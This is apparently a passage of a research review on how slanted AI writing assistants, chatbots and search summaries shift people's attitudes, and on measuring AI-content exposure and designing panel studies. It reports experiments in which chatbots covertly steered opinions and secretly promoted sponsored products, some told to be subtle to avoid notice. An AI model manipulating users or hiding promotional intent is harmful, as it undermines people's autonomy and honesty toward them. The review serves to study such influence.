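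Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had about four times the odds of writing about it. Their odds of writing about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continued whatever people had started, so someone who began with bullying would get suggestions about bullying. But the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, and essays written with the critical assistant covered different topics from those written with the favourable one.

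The typical user took a quarter of the essay from the assistant but finished only about 10% sooner, apparently because reading and judging the suggestions also took time.

People may also come to believe what they have written. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the later experiments, gave Dolan several possible reasons. People might change their attitude to match their essay because they find the mismatch uncomfortable, or they might infer their opinion from the essay, much as an observer would. The arguments they have just written might also come to mind first when they answer the survey.

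This explanation has some support. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes moved less than those of people who saw suggestions as they typed, so new information alone doesn't seem to account for the whole effect. However, people may have skimmed the list and paid more attention to text that appeared at the cursor. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which fits the explanation only if they wrote slanted sentences of their own. To find out whether writing matters, researchers could show everyone the same suggestions and have only a random half write the essay.

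A third possibility is that people treat a suggestion as evidence of what others think. The office worker knows that her email program tries to predict likely words, so she might assume its suggested ending is what most people would say. Jakesch and colleagues discuss a related idea, that people adapt to what they think others expect of them, but participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant. Most participants considered the assistant knowledgeable, including many who disagreed with it. Participants were not asked how common they thought each opinion was, so this explanation remains untested. If it is right, slanted suggestions could change what people believe others think, even without changing their own attitudes.

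### Slanted answers

People who never use a writing assistant may still read AI-written answers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on debated topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and support for policies closer to the summary's side than people who saw none. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the office worker's breakfast search, although she would be free to skip the summary.

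In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans used a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and about four in five began by asking what the subject was. Their opinions generally moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own party's views. But the conservative chatbot had no detectable effect on Republicans' views of subjects that conservatives usually support, probably because they already agreed with it. On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot also made people in both parties more favourable to these subjects, so comparing a slanted model with a supposedly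 neutral one can hide a slant that both models share.

In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services and asked the chatbot for feedback. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points. The slanted and neutral chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness.

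Chatbots may shift users' views through emphasis alone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but appealed to different values. On average, their preferences moved in the direction of the appeal, but more than half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring higher spending kept or strengthened their original position. These results call for caution because the final analysis did not include 178 of the 514 people recruited. If the resistance is real, a slanted assistant could push some users one way and others the opposite way, with little change in the average.

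These slants were all deliberate, but *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) also tested a model without assigning it a side. People in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When the model was told to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, participants' opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction on an 11-point scale, relative to those of people who only recorded their own views. With no assigned position, the model still moved opinions 0.37 points the same way (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 0.6).

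A model's ordinary lean can therefore have about two fifths of the effect of a deliberate lean, at least on this topic and when people discuss nothing else for ten minutes. This may not hold for other topics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect.

Models can also introduce a lean when people only want help with wording. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that Google's small Gemma 3 model, asked to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning, made the posts more favourable to the subject on every topic tested except atheism. Across models and topics, this lean was only moderately correlated with the opinions models expressed when asked directly (r = 0.41), so a developer that checks for bias by asking its model for opinions could miss much of the lean. Röttger and colleagues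 found that such rewriting also gives readers a distorted picture of the writers.

### Two exposures in a row

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 Americans two things on the same topic, in either order: a page of search results with an AI overview, and an AI-made podcast. The two either leaned the same way or were both balanced. People rated their attitude from −3 to 3 before the first, between the two and after the second. About 41% ended where they had begun. The rest became firmer or less firm in their views, or switched sides, but some of this could be ordinary inconsistency in answering the same question three times.

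The changes below are relative to people who received balanced material in the same order:

| Slant and order | After the first | Added by the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, podcast first | +0.64 | −0.28 | +0.36 |
| For, search first | −0.16 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Against, podcast first | −0.44 | −0.17 | −0.61 |
| Against, search first | +0.35 | −0.51 | −0.16 |

Only the changes of +0.64 and −0.51 were statistically significant, and each group had about 80 people. Still, attitudes moved in the direction of the slant after all four podcasts but after only one of the four search pages. A likely reason is that the search pages all contained results from both sides and differed mainly in the order of those results, while a slanted podcast concentrated on one side. There is little sign in the table that the effects of the two exposures added up, but the search pages may have been too weak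 to add much.

Wang and colleagues also report that hearing the podcast first led to more attitude change. But the difference they cite is between the groups' ratings before anyone had seen or heard anything, so the order can't have caused it.

### Do people notice the slant?

Most people in the writing experiments did not notice the assistant's slant. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants whose view matched the assistant's said that its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. A slant may therefore be hardest to see for people who already lean that way.

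People may also not notice that their views have changed. At the end of the experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media before it started. The groups' answers differed by 0.14 SD, although random assignment should have made their earlier opinions about equal. Some people seem to have remembered their old view as closer to their new one than it was. A survey that asks people whether AI has changed their minds would miss these changes.

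In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of participants who used a slanted chatbot called it biased when asked directly, which is not much better than guessing. The chatbot influenced these participants about as much as it influenced the rest, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured awareness in a shopping task. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Some used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, and others used a chatbot:

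| How the tool promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot promoted them subtly | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot actively promoted books, and 14.6% did when it had instructions to be subtle. Subtle promotion also had a smaller effect on choices. It raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to 21 points above the 20% expected by chance, compared with 41 points above for active promotion. A promoter who expects to deal with the same customers for years might still accept the smaller effect in exchange for fewer complaints.

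Warnings and labels did little to protect people. The labels in the shopping task reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. In the second of the later autocomplete experiments, telling people about the bias either before or immediately after they wrote did not reduce the shift. General warnings also failed to weaken the effect of repetition on belief. Perhaps people can't correct for a slant unless they know how far it has moved them. Book choices are easier to shift than political views, since few people have settled opinions about unfamiliar novels.

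### What a weak slant would need to show

None of these studies measured whether the change in attitudes lasted beyond the session, and none exposed people to the same slant for weeks. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to see how much influence was possible, and 86% of the complete sentences their assistant suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant's suggestions would have a weaker and less consistent slant.

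It would also have fewer opportunities. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* notes that slanted suggestions may not matter much in simple emails, and most of the office worker's emails have nothing to do with rent control. Suppose an ordinary assistant's lean has a tenth of the effect found in 2023, or 0.02 SD each time she writes about the subject. In the carry-over model, her shift just after writing would eventually level off at these values, in SDs:

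| Daily carry-over | She writes about it weekly | She writes about it monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 95% | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.077 |

In half of these cases, repeated use adds little or nothing to the effect of one session. To establish drift, researchers would therefore have to find that people who used a slightly slanted assistant many times shifted further than people who used it once, and that the difference remained after they stopped. Writing may be more likely than skimming to produce a high carry-over, if Hill and colleagues are right that people mainly store opinions they have thought through.

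The assumption that a weak slant has a tenth of the effect matters as much as the carry-over. A weak slant might have no effect, if people accept only the occasional leaning phrase and forget it, or more than a tenth, because there is less for them to notice and resist. The effects of a model's ordinary lean in the feminism study and of subtle promotion in the bookshop don't settle this, because nobody measured how much weaker those slants were than the deliberate ones.

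Researchers could also look at what people write when the assistant is off. If months of slanted suggestions had changed the office worker's views and not just her drafts, a letter she wrote by hand to her council should lean the same way.

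## How can exposure to AI-made content be measured?

In most experiments so far, researchers knew how much AI-generated content people received because they supplied it. Outside experiments, they have to estimate it, and their estimates of how much AI-generated content exists are much better than their estimates of how much any one person sees.

### How much published content is synthetic?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of public webpages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate comes from running AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and correcting the results for the detectors' errors. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

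Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and the same main detector, but found signs of AI authorship in only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages written only in English. One reason for the gap is that Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages their detector flagged without adjusting for those it missed. They also seem to have used a stricter threshold, since their detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages from before ChatGPT in the study by Visokay and colleagues. A page that someone wrote and then tidied up with AI could easily count as synthetic in one study and human in the other.

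The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although most pages have no date. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports about 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at English-language articles and lists, and found that about half of the new ones since early 2025 were written mostly by AI, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

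Estimates for social media are less complete. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) found little AI-generated text in 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. The monthly share of comments flagged as AI-generated peaked at 8.5% in a forum for teenagers and never exceeded 1.3% in the main politics forum. But they deliberately flagged only the clearest cases, and they left out about three quarters of comments because detectors are unreliable on short texts.

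For images and video, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) relied on human judgement in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They examined 400 posts that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube returned in August 2026 for searches on sensitive subjects such as war and floods. They classed 11% as deepfakes, meaning generated or altered material that a viewer could mistake for real. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, reports in *The TikTok AI Slop Report* that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to a new account were low-quality AI videos. A new account has no viewing history, so this figure is a poor guide to what an established user sees.

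### How much of it do people see?

Most published content has hardly any audience. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new uploads to the music service on peak days in June 2026 but only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so people were listening to even less of this music. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and they would presumably get a larger share of streams on a service that recommended them.

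The web shows a weaker version of this pattern. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least central, which has many small business and personal sites. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports Graphite's finding that AI had written only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search.

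A person who searches often will probably come across AI-written sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025. AI had written most of the text on 13.6% of the sites it could classify, and 44% of searches had at least one such site in the top ten results.

AI summaries on search pages add to this exposure. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) examined the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025 and found that 58% of them had encountered at least one AI summary. Summaries appeared in 12,593 of their 68,879 Google searches, or 18%, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. That is an average of about 14 summaries per person that month, or roughly one every two days, and the number has probably grown since.

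None of these figures measures how much slant a person is exposed to. Suppose the office worker looks at 300 posts, pages and answers a day, a quarter of them synthetic, and one in 200 of the synthetic ones concerns rent control. She sees one of these every two or three days. If 60% of them favour rent control and 40% oppose it, the favourable ones outnumber the others by about one a fortnight. Nobody has measured this difference, which is the number that matters most for drift in her view of rent control.

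### Why detectors mislead

Suppose 30% of the items in someone's feed are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the human ones. It flags

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34

or 34% of the feed. The total is nearly right because the two kinds of error mostly cancel, but about one flag in five is wrong. If only 3% of the feed were synthetic, the same detector would report about 12%, and more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

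Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The corrected figure here is (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 30%. The correction doesn't identify which flags were wrong, so it is little help in determining whether a particular post changed a particular reader's attitude.

Measuring exposure also requires knowing the detector's error rates on the kind of material being studied. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of human text in standard tests. On real pages from before 2022, almost none of which AI could have written, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A person who reads a bilingual local newspaper would therefore look heavily exposed when she isn't. If bilingual readers also differ politically from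 other readers, the detector could create a false link between AI exposure and political views.

High agreement between AI detectors can be weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems. The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that two detectors from the same company agreed on 96% of pages. But they would have agreed on about 90% by chance, because most of the pages were human-written and both detectors rarely flagged anything.

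Newer models make AI-made content harder to detect. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the updated website builder Wix, and their method, which relies on a free detector, recognised none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector identified all 67 Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one. The detectors that Visokay and colleagues used are also free, so the 24% figure may be too low. A study that followed people for a year with one detector could record falling exposure simply because the models had improved.

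Pooling several texts from one source reduces the effect of random errors. He and Govindan judged each site on 15 pages and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites as AI-generated. Pooling works for a website with one kind of author, but not for a social feed, where every post has a different author.

### Watermarks and labels

Some AI tools mark their output with a hidden watermark or with metadata attached to the file. In principle, reading these marks avoids the guesswork of detection. EU law has required such machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market.

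In practice, many marks disappear or go unused. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and uploaded them to the four platforms in September 2026. Fifteen carried detectable marks, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads, ranging from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the metadata was gone, but marks that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read had survived.

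Labels were less common on posts by ordinary users. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes on sensitive subjects (33%) had a platform label. A study that counted only labelled items would miss the other two thirds. These might include the deepfakes most likely to affect people, if those who want to deceive take more care to remove the marks.

AI-generated text is even harder to identify, because metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a post. For most of what the office worker reads, a missing label is not evidence that a person wrote it.

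### Recording what one person sees

Researchers can ask people what they have seen, or record it in several ways:

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What people remember, on any device or offline | Synthetic content they didn't recognise or have forgotten |
| Browser or phone logging | Pages or apps opened, and when | Most posts inside apps and feeds; other devices |
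| Screen capture | Whatever was on the screen, including in apps | Sound, other devices and anything between captures |
| Data donation (users download their records from a service and share them) | Chats, viewing history and similar records | Whatever the service leaves out, often including posts the user scrolled past |
| Platform or chatbot logs | What one service showed each user | Everything the user saw elsewhere |

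Self-report is cheap and is the only one of these methods that covers face-to-face conversations. But people can't report seeing or hearing AI-made content if they don't recognise it as AI-made. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people did only slightly better than guessing, and in Deezer's survey, 97% could not tell two AI songs from a human one. Questions about using a chatbot should work better, since people usually know when they are using one.

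Browsing logs don't rely on people's memory, but they often miss relevant activity. Pew's browsing data left out apps, pages behind a login, personalised feeds such as TikTok's, and any device people had not registered. In that data, 13% of people visited an AI tool's website during the month, while a third of adults had said in an earlier survey that they had used a chatbot at some point. Both figures could be right, because the survey covered a longer period and the logs left out apps. Commercial panels have similar gaps. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) used a panel that records web addresses and times for a large sample of American households, but only on desktop computers.

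Screen capture fills the largest of these gaps because it records what people view inside apps. It also records private messages from friends who never agreed to take part, so many people would refuse it. Those who accept may be unusually trusting of technology, which could bias a study of attitudes to AI. Data donation is less intrusive because people can review their files before sharing them, but they may remove the most revealing parts.

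With a chatbot's own logs, unlike anything else in the table, the researcher knows that every answer is synthetic and has its exact wording, so no detector is needed. Outside researchers seldom have access to such logs, and data from platforms is not much easier to get. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to extract AI labels from the platforms' pages because the official research tools don't include them.

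Researchers cannot tell from a log how closely someone read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compares news readers who had AI answers in their search results with readers who did not. The site showed the first group an average of 126 words of AI answers per reader, about 6% of all the words in the answers and articles they opened. On pages with an AI answer, readers spent 0.86 seconds per word of the answer. Most adults read about four words a second, so these readers evidently spent much of that time on something else, perhaps the list of articles.

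A sensible compromise would be to log every participant's browsing and capture the screens of a small, paid subsample for a week. Comparing the two would show how much exposure the logs miss and for which participants.

### How measurement error shrinks an effect

Suppose every ten additional synthetic items a week really move people's attitudes by 0.05 SD, but researchers have only people's own estimates of how many they see. These estimates vary partly because exposure varies and partly because people guess wrong. The share that comes from real differences is the measure's reliability:

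reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

where variance is the SD squared. If real exposure has an SD of 10 items and the errors have an SD of about 12, reliability is roughly 100/(100 + 150), or 0.4. The researchers would then find

observed slope = reliability × true slope = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02

because many of the people who report high exposure have only overestimated it, and their attitudes have moved no more than anyone else's.

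Researchers who know the reliability can divide the estimate by it to recover 0.05, but this widens the confidence interval by the same factor. Reliability is also hard to estimate. Asking people twice reveals only errors that change between the two occasions, but someone who never recognises AI images will give the same wrong answer both times.

The formula assumes that errors are random, but they may not be. People who dislike AI may be quicker to suspect it, and so report more of it in surveys. Reported exposure would then correlate with hostility to AI even if exposure had no effect. A detector can also exaggerate the effect of exposure. With the error rates in the earlier example, it would score a feed that is 10% synthetic at 18% and one that is 50% synthetic at 50%. The measured difference would be 32 points instead of 40, so the effect of each point would look a quarter larger than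 it is.

Random assignment avoids most of this trouble, because researchers can compare the groups they assigned without knowing what each person saw. They still need to know how much exposure differed between the groups.

### When the control group is exposed too

If one group in an experiment sees 100 slanted items, the control group sees 80, and each item moves attitudes by 0.001 SD, the full effect of 100 items is 0.10 SD, but the groups differ by only 0.02 SD. A reader who took 0.02 SD as the effect of the content would underestimate it by a factor of five, because the control group was exposed to the content too.

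If researchers know how many AI-made items each group saw, they can calculate the effect per item and scale it up, but only if every item adds the same amount. Belief in repeated trivia instead rises by about the same amount with each doubling of exposures. If attitudes follow the same pattern, an experiment comparing 80 items with 100 would show about a twentieth of the effect of going from one item to 100, because the first increase is about a third of a doubling and the second is more than six and a half doublings.

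This is a realistic worry for any study that takes an AI feature away from some users. If a search company hid its AI summaries from the office worker, she would still click on AI-written pages, and her colleagues would still paste chatbot answers into their emails. The study would measure only the effect that the summaries add to her other exposure to AI content. A company might want that number, but it is a poor estimate of the total effect of AI-generated content on her.

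As with television, the control group can pick up some of the effect from other people. If it picks up a quarter of the extra shift, the difference between the groups falls from 0.02 SD to 0.015 SD, even though the content has influenced more people. This kind of comparison therefore detects less of an idea's influence when the idea spreads well by word of mouth. Assigning whole towns or workplaces to each group would help, but people also influence others online who live or work elsewhere.

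### Chatbot words in human speech

If nearly everyone is exposed to AI-made content, researchers can look for traces of it in the whole population. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) examined transcripts of podcasts and of academic talks on YouTube. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, though this is less likely in a casual podcast. People who used the words in spontaneous speech had probably picked them up from AI, either directly or through other people.

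Typical AI words such as "delve" show that AI-generated language has reached people, but they are a poor measure of how much has. In the web text that Bestvater and colleagues studied, a set of these words roughly doubled in frequency between early 2023 and early 2024. Their frequency then hardly changed over the next two years, while the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Newer models may use these words less, and writers may delete "delve" now that it is widely seen as a sign of AI.

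A change in vocabulary also doesn't show a change in attitude, because people often pick up words from those around them without adopting their opinions. The office worker can start saying "delve" in meetings and still hold the same views on rents and AI. Words that carry a judgement, unlike "delve" or "meticulous", would be more interesting. If chatbots usually called rent caps "tenant protections" and people began to do the same, that might be an early sign of drift, or the phrase might just have become the usual name for the policy. Researchers would have to ask people whether they support rent caps to tell the difference.

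## How can a study detect slow drift, and how large must it be?

To detect slow drift, researchers need to question the same people several times and compare those who had more exposure with those who had less. They usually need thousands of participants, because the effects are small compared with how much people differ.

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so each person's first answer serves as a baseline for their later ones. If researchers surveyed different people each time, they could learn that support for rent control had grown in a city, but not who had changed their minds.

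### What can go wrong in a panel

People sometimes leave panels for reasons related to their attitudes. Suppose an assistant slanted towards rent control changes no one's attitude, but a fifth of its users find it irritating and quit. If support for rent control averaged 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 across the whole group and 40 among those who quit, the remaining users average 52.5. Compared with a neutral group in which everyone stayed, that looks like a drift of 0.10 SD.

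The best remedy for dropout is to keep surveying people who stop using the assistant and to count them in their original group. If some can't be reached, researchers can give extra weight to participants who resemble them, but this works only if the missing people also have similar attitudes. A more cautious approach is to calculate how far dropout could have shifted the estimate. If 80% of the neutral group and 78% of the slanted group finish, researchers can remove the 2.5% of neutral-group finishers with the most favourable attitudes, so that both groups have lost the same share, and then repeat the calculation removing the least favourable 2.5% instead. If answers follow a bell curve, the estimate moves by about 0.06 SD in each direction. This is more than the effect of hidden persuasion that Kalla found, so even a two-point difference in dropout can cast doubt on a small effect.

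Answering a question can also change later answers. After a survey in January, the office worker might read more about rent control, or she might try to give the same answer in March. This doesn't bias the comparison if it happens equally in both groups. But the question might also alert people to an assistant's slant, and only one group uses a slanted assistant. Researchers can hide the question among many others and survey a random part of each group only at the end. If the effect is the same in those people, the earlier surveys probably didn't distort it.

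A question's meaning can change even when its wording doesn't. In 2019, people might have taken "AI assistant" to mean a talking speaker, and they now take it to mean something that can book a flight. A control group helps here too, unless the exposure changes the meaning. If one group's assistant uses "rent control" for a limit on yearly increases and the other's uses it for a complete freeze, the groups may be rating different policies. Describing the policy is safer, for example as "a law that limits yearly rent increases to 3%". Researchers can also ask people to rate a few fixed examples in every survey, to check whether a rating of 60 still means the same thing.

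Extreme answers tend to become milder the next time, even if nothing has happened in between, because an extreme answer partly reflects an unusual day. This is regression to the mean. When answers have the same spread both times,

expected second answer = average + correlation × (first answer − average)

If the average is 50 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, people who first answered 90 will average 82 the second time. A study that recruited only strong supporters and had no control group could mistake those 8 points for drift. In Kalla's experiment, participants with the unmodified chatbot should have moved towards the middle in the same way, so comparing the groups removes the problem.

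A control group also accounts for most outside events, such as a sudden rise in rents, if researchers survey both groups on the same days. But an event can also change the effect of the exposure. For example, a slanted assistant may have little further effect on attitudes once the council has passed a rent cap and every local newspaper has covered it. Researchers can start participants in different months so that a single event doesn't reach everyone at the same stage.

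These remedies are not enough if people choose their own exposure, because the attitudes of heavy and light users may already have been changing at different speeds. Without random assignment, researchers have to rely on their analysis to account for this difference.

### Which analyses can support a causal claim?

The simplest analysis compares the final answers of randomly assigned groups and adjusts for their first answers, as in the single-exposure tests. It assumes only that the assignment was random, that dropout didn't make the groups different, and that people in one group didn't influence people in the other. Researchers should adjust only for what they measured before the exposure began. If a slanted assistant works partly by winning people's trust, adjusting for trust measured in the second month would remove part of the effect.

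With several surveys, researchers can fit a growth curve to each person's answers:

attitude in month t = starting level + slope × t + error

In a randomised study, the difference between the groups' average slopes is the effect of exposure on how fast attitudes change. Without randomisation, researchers have to assume that heavy and light users would have had the same slopes if they had not been exposed, which is hard to check.

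Extrapolating in a straight line can also mislead. With a daily push of 0.005 SD and a carry-over of 95%, the shift levels off at 0.10 SD, but a straight line drawn through the shift at 90 days would predict 0.40 SD after a year, four times that ceiling. *From Data to Causes II* (Zyphur, Voelkle and colleagues, 2020) classes growth curves as "static" models because they leave out how one period affects the next.

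Exposure can have an effect even when attitudes stay flat over time. Long (2025), in *Maintaining Partisan Identity*, surveyed 268 people up to 22 times about their party identity, partisan media use and political discussions. Communication with their own side helped people maintain their party identity, and strong identities tended to weaken without it. An AI assistant could similarly sustain an attitude that would otherwise fade, and researchers would see this only by comparing its users with people who had stopped using it.

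The cross-lagged panel model is a popular way to study exposure and attitudes that may influence each other. Researchers measure both in every survey and estimate two equations:

attitude now = p × earlier attitude + q × earlier exposure + error

exposure now = s × earlier exposure + u × earlier attitude + error

Researchers often interpret q as the effect of exposure on attitudes and u as the effect of attitudes on exposure. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that this can lead them to infer effects that don't exist. The model assumes "no trait-like individual differences that endure" (*A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)*, 2017). It treats everyone as varying around the same average, so it can't account for some people consistently liking rent control more than others do.

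A small example shows what happens when that assumption is false. Suppose AI summaries have no effect on views of rent control, and these views have no effect on how many summaries people read. Each person has a usual level of both, which accounts for 70% of the variance in each measure, and the rest is random monthly variation. The usual levels correlate at 0.4, perhaps because young renters tend to be high on both. Attitudes in two different months then correlate at 0.7, and exposure correlates with attitude at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, whichever months researchers compare. With both measures in SDs, the first equation gives

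q = (0.28 − 0.7 × 0.28)/(1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.09

Each SD of exposure appears to shift attitudes by 0.09 SD, although the true effect is zero. This happens because one month's answer is an imperfect measure of a person's usual view, and her exposure gives more information about it. By the same arithmetic, u is also 0.09, so researchers would report a reinforcing spiral. With about 500 participants, they would have an 80% chance of finding q statistically significant, and adding more participants would only make the false result look more certain. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports that, in simulations with realistic assumptions, the model is very likely to find effects that aren't there and can sometimes underestimate real ones.

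The alternative that Hamaker and colleagues proposed gives each person her own usual level and relates only the departures from it. For example, it tests whether the office worker becomes more favourable than usual after a month in which she read more summaries than usual. It needs at least three surveys, and researchers still have to assume that no unmeasured influence that changes over time, such as a new job or a rent rise, affects both exposure and attitudes. *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022) makes the same distinction between models that require researchers to have measured every confounder and models that can remove unmeasured confounders only if they are stable over time.

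This correction can hide drift that happened before the study began. If the office worker had used a slanted assistant for three years before the first survey, most of her drift would already be part of her usual level, and the correction would remove it. Hamaker (2023) notes in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that defenders of the older model make a related argument, that many psychological theories concern long-lasting differences. That's a fair point, but the older model doesn't recover the drift either, because it can't separate drift from the other reasons heavy users might differ.

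Earlier attitudes can also affect later exposure, which makes the effect of exposure harder to estimate. The office worker may ask about rent control more often once she views it more favorably. If researchers estimating the effect of six months of exposure ignore her attitude in February, they overlook one reason for her later exposure. If they adjust for it in an ordinary regression, they remove part of the effect of January's exposure, because that exposure helped shape her February attitude.

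Marginal structural models deal with this by weighting people. Suppose 80% of people who support rent control in February then use the assistant heavily. Researchers give each heavy user among these supporters a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each light user a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Among 100 supporters, the 80 heavy users now count as 100 people, and so do the 20 light users. Once researchers weight opponents the same way, heavy use no longer depends on February's attitude. They do this for every month, multiply each person's weights together and compare the weighted groups.

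*Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures* (Mulder, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a comparison requires. Researchers must have measured everything that influences both exposure and later attitudes. Every kind of person must have some chance of both heavy and light use at each stage. Where that chance is small, the weights become extreme. A person with a 20% chance of her actual exposure in each of five months gets a weight of 3,125, so a few such people could determine the result. The exposure must also be well defined, and "heavy AI use" is too broad if it covers both recipes and politics.

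These requirements are hard to meet even for a familiar question. Mulder and colleagues used a Dutch panel to illustrate how to estimate the effect of two years without smoking on body weight. The panel had no data on how people quit or how much energy they consumed, and the researchers warned that interpreting their example causally would be incorrect. Nobody has a comparable list of the factors that lead people both to use AI and to change their politics.

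Researchers also have to decide which feature of a person's exposure history matters. *Marginal Structural Models*, De Stavola and Daniel's commentary on social disadvantage and health, distinguishes the total amount of exposure, exposure during a sensitive period, and chains in which one exposure leads to another. Total exposure seems the natural measure for drift, but the early plateaus in the companionship trial suggest that the first week with a chatbot may matter more than the tenth.

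### How many people does a study need?

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a typical error of √(2/n) SD. To be significant at the 5% level, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 times that error, and to have an 80% chance of this, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the error. Writing d for the true effect in SDs and solving for n gives

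n per group ≈ 2 × 2.8²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. Baseline answers reduce it, because researchers can multiply n by 1 minus the square of the correlation between first and last answers. With a correlation of 0.8, they need only 36% as many:

| True effect | Example | People per group | With baseline answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One openly persuasive conversation | 120 | 45 |
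| 0.10 SD | Ceiling for 0.005 SD a day at 95% carry-over | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.005 SD | One very small exposure | 628,000 | 226,000 |

If Kalla's three groups were equal in size and the correlation was 0.8, the experiment had about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD.

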